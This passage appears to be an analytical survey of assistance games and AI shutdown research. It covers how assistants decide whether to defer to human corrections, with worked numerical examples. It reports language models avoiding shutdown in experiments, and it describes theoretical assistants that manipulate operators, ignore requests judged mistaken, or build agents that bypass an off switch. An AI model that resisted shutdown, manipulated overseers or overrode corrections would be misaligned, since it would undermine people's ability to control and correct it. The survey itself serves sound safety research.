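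The example depends on a mistaken prior. The robot assumes that the two possible goals are equally common, but one occurs twice as often in the data, and the worse model's error happens to compensate for this. If both the human model and the prior were exactly right, no other model could do better on average. But designers never have an exact model, and a model that is closer to the truth isn't guaranteed to do better than one that is further away. In Hong and colleagues' Lunar Lander test, better human models did lead to better inferences, but each improvement moved the model straight toward the players' actual behavior.

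The literal assumption also has risks. In the block-building example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the robot that nobody could stop made this assumption. Milli and Dragan's theorem compares two kinds of mismatch but does not guarantee a good outcome under either.

### Sharing the controls

When a person shares control of a robot that she steers remotely, the robot usually predicts her goal and then helps her reach it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) instead describes a robot that helps while it is still unsure of the goal, by choosing movements that suit several possible goals. In the paper's user study, each participant picked up objects with both systems. The study measured how long people took, how much they steered and which system they preferred. Laidlaw and colleagues count this work among the early small-scale assistance games.

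A longer paper, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), reports results for two remote-control tasks. The robot that allowed for several goals did better on every objective measure in both, but users' preferences differed between the tasks. They significantly preferred this robot for the more complex task, which involved eating, though individuals varied greatly in what they wanted from the robot. A reward function that counted only time and effort would miss these differences. If Alice minds losing control of the robot, an assistant that saves her ten seconds by taking over may leave her worse off.

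A recent experiment used the noisily rational model to teach people a skill. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, built a coach for people learning to race simulated drones. At each moment the drone carries out a mixture of two commands:

λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × learner's command

The coach chooses λ separately for each control. In training, it worked with simulated learners whose noise level fell as their skill rose.

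The study had 33 participants, 11 for each of three coaches. After about 40 minutes of practice, those with the new coach flew unassisted laps 28 percent faster than before. The improvement was 11 percent with a coach that reduced its help on a fixed schedule, and 6 percent with a copilot that intervened just enough to keep the drone safe and on course. Failures per lap fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.1, respectively. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but only the new coach produced a reliable improvement in both speed and failures. Its users were also less likely than the others to feel that their coach intervened too much.

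Wang and colleagues point out that this is not an assistance game, because the learner and the coach have different objectives. The learner wants fast laps now, while the coach's reward depends on how well she would fly alone. Their comparison still raises a problem for assistance games. People helped by a copilot that prevented failures became little better at flying, and an assistant that quietly corrects its user's mistakes might leave her no better at noticing them herself. But the experiment measured flying skill, so it does not show whether that would happen.

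### Corrections and shutdown

None of these experiments measured whether an assistant accepts shutdown from real people who sometimes press the switch by mistake, or how often it accepts their corrections. Participants in the Minecraft study did correct their assistant, and they praised it for removing several wrong blocks after they had broken one or two. However, this evidence comes from their comments rather than a count of accepted corrections, and they had no command to stop the assistant. In the study of picture requests, people could end the questions at any time, but the software enforced this, so the assistant could not refuse.

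In the Minecraft game, such a measurement might reveal that a difference of one percentage point in the human model determines whether the assistant accepts a correction. Suppose the assistant is 95 percent sure that a block belongs in a wall, the player breaks it, and players break half of all wrong blocks. If the assistant assumes that players break 2 percent of correct blocks by accident, the probability that this block was correct falls to 43 percent, and the assistant should leave the gap. If it assumes 3 percent, the probability is 53 percent, and it should put the block back.

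This creates a tension between helpfulness and deference. The most helpful assistants were trained with the simulated players that behaved most like people, including by making mistakes. Such assistants can learn to undo those mistakes. An assistant trained with a near-perfect player has less reason to override anyone, but it was among the least helpful in the simulations.

Researchers could test this with the existing game, because it stores the intended house and they can therefore tell which corrections are right. They could count how often the assistant rebuilds blocks that the player was right to break, and check whether this becomes more common as the assistant grows more confident. They could then add a stop order that the assistant can ignore. The stakes would still be low, since a wrongly rebuilt block loses one point and the player can break it again, whereas people want an off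 switch mainly for actions that nobody can undo.

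## Designs that rely less on human rationality

An assistant that maximizes someone's reward will undo her decisions whenever it is confident that they are mistakes. To prevent this, designers can require deference outright or give the assistant a more robust model of people. Each proposal below takes one of these approaches and drops only some of the assumptions about people.

### False alarms and missed alarms

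*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) offers a framework for comparing such designs. In its model, the assistant first takes an action that may influence the human, the human then requests shutdown or doesn't, and the assistant decides whether to comply. Carey and Everitt define two ways this can go well.

The first, shutdown instructability, has three parts. The assistant is obedient, meaning it shuts down whenever the human asks. It ensures that she is vigilant, meaning she asks whenever letting it continue would be worse, given what she knows. It is also cautious, meaning that shutting it down does no harm on average, so it cannot avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that such an assistant never leaves her worse off on average than a neutral baseline. This guarantee holds even if she requests shutdown far more often than necessary.

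The second, shutdown alignment, does not depend on her request. The assistant shuts down whenever continuing would be worse by her values and on her information, whether or not she asks. According to the paper, an assistance-game agent has this property under four conditions:

- It knows her values from what it has observed.
- It controls whether it shuts down.
- She never requests shutdown when continuing would be better.
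- It knows everything that she has observed.

The third condition is the one that demands rationality. If it holds, every request proves that shutdown is right, so the assistant complies. If she sometimes asks needlessly, an assistant that knows her values and her information can recognize those requests as mistakes and will ignore them. (The other three conditions seem to be enough for shutdown alignment itself, because an assistant that knows all this will stop by itself when it should. The third makes it obedient as well.)

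Instructability therefore allows the human to raise false alarms but not to miss real ones, and the third condition allows the reverse. Suppose hotels are worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, and she refuses every hotel worth less than 20. She is vigilant, so an obedient assistant never books her a bad hotel, but her needless refusals lower her average from 40.5 to 38.5. An assistance-game agent that knows her habit books without asking, because that averages 40. If she instead approves every hotel, obedience does not protect her, but an assistant that knows her tastes will turn down the bad hotels itself.

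Obedience has a further advantage if the human's values change. Carey and Everitt prove that an assistant that is obedient and ensures her vigilance will leave her at least as well off as shutting it down would, under every change in her values that keeps her vigilant. They also prove that no other assistant guarantees this, so shutdown alignment is not enough. In their counterexample, a shutdown-aligned assistant gains slightly by manipulating the human, which distorts her stated preference in a way the assistant expects to be able to decode. An assistant that left her alone and followed her instruction would get her 2/3. With manipulation, she gets slightly more than that on average if the assistant is right about the distortion, but −2/3 if the manipulation affects her differently.

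### Obeying without judging the request

Carey and Everitt also analyze three algorithms that do not ask whether a request is justified.

| Algorithm | How it handles shutdown | What it needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | A compensating reward removes any gain from causing or preventing a request | They stay vigilant if the assistant is indifferent |
| Causal indifference | The assistant prepares for a request but plans as if it could not change the chance of one | They stay vigilant if the assistant is indifferent |
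| Constrained optimization | The assistant pursues any goal, using only plans that are obedient, cautious and keep people vigilant | At least one such plan exists |

All three designs allow for people requesting shutdown by mistake, but still assume that people request it whenever they should. The two indifference methods also require shutdown to be harmless. Under utility indifference, the assistant does not prepare for a shutdown request and may build other agents that ignore the button. Causal indifference fixes this as long as some obedient plan exists.

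Indifference to a request does not make an assistant protect the human's judgment. In one example, an operator wants shutdown half the time but may fail to request it if the assistant manipulates her. Under both indifference methods, the assistant manipulates her because its ordinary goal favors doing so. She ends up with −1/4 on average, compared with 0 if the assistant had shut down.

Constrained optimization avoids this by definition, but vigilance and caution are defined by the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt point out that designers who had that function could simply maximize it. They suggest approximations, such as penalties for irreversible effects and AI advisers that debate a plan's merits. Their guarantee holds only if the human is certain to be vigilant, and people fall far short of that. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants accepted at least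 39 percent of flawed recommendations unchanged.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) does not even assume that the assistant is trying to maximize human utility. It describes a way to convert any goal into one that leads the assistant to accept shutdown. Such an assistant needs no theory of how people reveal their preferences, but it relies entirely on the people in charge of it to stop it at the right time.

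### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi gives the assistant five separate objectives, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of these, with weights far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for failing to defer. Benavoli and colleagues argue that AI safety requires non-Archimedean utilities, in which no amount of one good outweighs another. A weighted sum can imitate such a utility only if the task reward is bounded.

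Suppose the task reward is between −90 and 90, and ignore the three middle objectives. Waiting scores +1 for deference, while acting without approval or shutting down unasked scores −1. Acting can earn at most 180 more task reward than waiting, so any weight above 90 on deference makes waiting the best choice, whatever Alice's error rate.

Nayebi's first theorem extends this to all five objectives in a single round. Every optimal assistant waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, regardless of the human's error rate or who has better information. The result follows almost directly from rewarding the assistant enough for waiting, but that reward does remove the incentive to bypass an unreliable person. The design also helps in the operating-system example, because Nayebi's assistant can tell the user which code it has.

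The theorem guarantees that the assistant acts only with the overseer's permission, but not that this protects her from harm. Nayebi gives an example in which the plan is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. The assistant behaves as intended, and she gets −2. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi has to assume vigilance and caution, as Carey and Everitt did.

A second theorem covers objectives that the assistant has learned imperfectly. The probability that it acts without approval, shuts down unasked, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most

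(1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + 1/m₃) × (planning error + 4 × model error)

The margins m₁, m₂ and m₃ measure how far the weights on deference, truth and low impact outweigh everything below them. With weights of 12, 6, 5, 4 and 1, a task reward between −1 and 1, and an all-or-nothing impact penalty, the margins are 8, 4 and 2. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 4.4 percent.

But the model error is the error in the weighted sum, so if the assistant misjudges the deference score by 0.01, the weight of 12 turns this into 0.12 and the bound rises to about 43 percent. Increasing all the weights does not help, because it magnifies such errors as much as the margins. The theorem also requires the error to be small in every possible situation, although the paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average. A component trained mostly on routine requests could have a tiny average error and still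 fail in an emergency.

The version for many rounds is much weaker. It requires each margin to exceed anything the assistant could gain in later rounds, and the large weights count toward that gain too. These conditions can all hold only if the assistant values the next round at less than about a tenth of the current one. At that rate, each extra round adds to the bound a term at least ten times larger than the last. The guarantee that people benefit over many rounds is effectively empty, because it requires the worst safe situation to yield the highest possible task reward. The theorems therefore support ranked objectives for single decisions but give little support for using them in an assistant that works for Alice for years. The version of the paper published in 2026 says the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

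### Broader models of the human

Another approach keeps the assistance game but gives the assistant several models of the human, with a probability for each. Designers then don't have to know how people err, but one of the models still has to be about right. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, for example, the human's type includes her tastes and her degree of rationality.

For a single decision, the assistant's incentive to defer is the average of its incentives under each model of the human, weighted by the models' probabilities. If Alice errs at a constant rate under each model, the assistant defers when her average error rate is below min(G, L)/(G + L). Suppose she errs 0.5 percent of the time under one model and 10 percent under another. For hotels worth between −10 and 90, the threshold is 1.2 percent, so the assistant asks her only if the second model's probability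 is below 7.6 percent. If she answers at random under the second model, the limit on its probability falls to 1.5 percent. For hotels worth between −40 and 60, that limit is 61 percent.

A single mistake can therefore remove a confident assistant's incentive to ask Alice. Suppose the assistant initially assigns a 5 percent probability to the careless model and then sees her make one clear error. That probability jumps to 51 percent, because the error is 20 times as likely under the careless model. She then has to make 26 correct choices in a row before the assistant starts asking her again.

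Robot navigation uses the same method with nearly the opposite effect. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that tracks which goals and noise levels best explain a pedestrian's movements, and allows both to change over time. If the pedestrian seems erratic, the robot's predictions spread out, which gives it a reason to keep its distance. In the off-switch game, an erratic human gives the robot a reason to act without deferring to her. Doubt about people therefore makes a machine more careful when it is trying to avoid harming them, but not when it relies on them for advice. Allowing goals and noise levels to change is still useful in both cases, because it stops the assistant from becoming permanently certain of what Alice wants.

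*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests modeling people as acting partly from habit and partly by noisily rational choice, without assuming that they predict each other correctly. The assistant's deference depends heavily on which habit it expects. Suppose Alice decides rationally except when habit takes over. If her habit is to refuse, an assistant with the −10 to 90 range stops asking once she follows it more than 1.2 percent of the time. If her habit is to click "approve", the assistant's incentive to ask shrinks but never reaches zero, even though her approval becomes a worse safeguard.

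Lazarski and Fernández Fisac change a different assumption, that people act as if the robot were not there. Because of that assumption, nobody could stop the literal robot in their block-building task once it was confident enough in the wrong shape. The first shape needs the next block at the side, while the second needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. Their new robot expects the human to choose the move that best shows what she wants. Someone who wanted the second shape would have put her block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the first shape. With this robot, she can always get the shape she wants, whatever it believed at the start.

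They argue that this gives people more control even if the model of them is inaccurate. A person could achieve more with such a robot, but she won't necessarily get a better result. Suppose 80 percent of people want the second shape and nobody is trying to signal anything. Half of the people who want that shape will place a block at the side, so the new robot builds the wrong shape 40 percent of the time. A literal robot given the 80 percent figure always builds the second shape, so it is wrong only 20 percent of the time.

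### Requiring deference only in some circumstances

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad proposes a narrower requirement. An agent should shut down on request in specified circumstances, not try to prevent requests in those circumstances, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. He is concerned with circumstances in which the agent's actions would cause an existential catastrophe. People would no longer need to be reliable about everyday matters such as hotels, but they would still have to recognize a catastrophe in time.

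Thorstad argues that a request to stop is itself strong evidence of danger, especially if people can express how worried they are. Suppose the assistant thinks a plan has a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster valued at -1,000 and is otherwise worth 40. If people would refuse a disastrous plan 90 percent of the time and a harmless one 10 percent of the time, a refusal raises the assistant's estimate of the chance of disaster to only 0.9 percent, and the plan's expected value is still about 31. If people also had an emergency stop that they would use for 90 percent of disastrous plans but only 0.1 percent of harmless ones, using it would raise the estimate to 47 percent, and the assistant would stop.

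This works only if the assistant gives the disaster some probability and believes people rarely press the emergency stop by mistake. It can also fail if the assistant decides whether the special circumstances apply. The assistant in Russell's climate example would not think it was causing a catastrophe, because its prior gave too little weight to an orange sky. Designers would do better to define the circumstances by features that others can check, such as whether an action is irreversible.

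Thorstad also doubts that current evidence shows that shutdown is very difficult. He discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through math problems and learned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent or less for the two OpenAI models but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Unclear instructions therefore seem to account for much of the resistance, but the task involved no serious harm and no human whose judgment the models had reason to doubt.

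### The price of deferring to mistaken people

An assistant forced to defer sometimes carries out decisions it correctly identifies as mistakes. *The Veto Variable* takes this lesson from Milli and colleagues, who showed that obeying people can lead to worse outcomes when they err. The next table shows how always asking changes Alice's average result, compared with booking outright. The assistant believes that hotels are worth between −10 and 90, but in the third column the true range is −40 to 60.

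| How Alice decides | Effect if the belief is right | Effect if it is wrong | How likely the error must be for the rule to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs 2% of the time | −0.3 | +7.5 | 4% |
| Refuses anything worth less than 20 | −1.5 | +6 | 20% |
| Errs 10% of the time | −3.6 | +5.4 | 40% |
| Tosses a coin | −20 | −5 | Never |

If Alice is fairly reliable, the rule protects against a bad prior and does little harm when the prior is good, but if she is very unreliable, it makes things worse even when the prior is wrong. An assistant would ask without the rule if it gave the second range a probability above the figure in the last column. Forced deference is therefore most useful against errors that designers worry about but cannot describe well enough to put into the prior.

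Some requests are also harmful in themselves. Carey and Everitt accept that designers may have to limit users' control when users make unreasonable requests. They note that abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. The hard-coded stop and the trial period of obedience described earlier have a similar drawback because both make the assistant carry out mistaken orders along with correct ones.

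Thorstad calls lost performance of this kind a "safety tax". His main example is a method by Cullen and colleagues that trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. The method needs no model of human judgment, but the agents choose at random between a short run and a long one even when the long one is far more useful. If an agent trained this way could collect 1 coin in a short run and 100 in a long one, it would average about 50, while an ordinary agent would collect 100.

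The table above leaves out the time that Alice spends answering. If each request for approval lowers her payoff by 1, then even when she errs only 2 percent of the time, always asking is worthwhile only if the assistant's belief has at least a 17 percent chance of being wrong, up from 4 percent. The assistant could instead be allowed to act without waiting for approval but required to obey a stop order. This would avoid most of the loss, but Alice would have to notice the problem herself before the action was complete.
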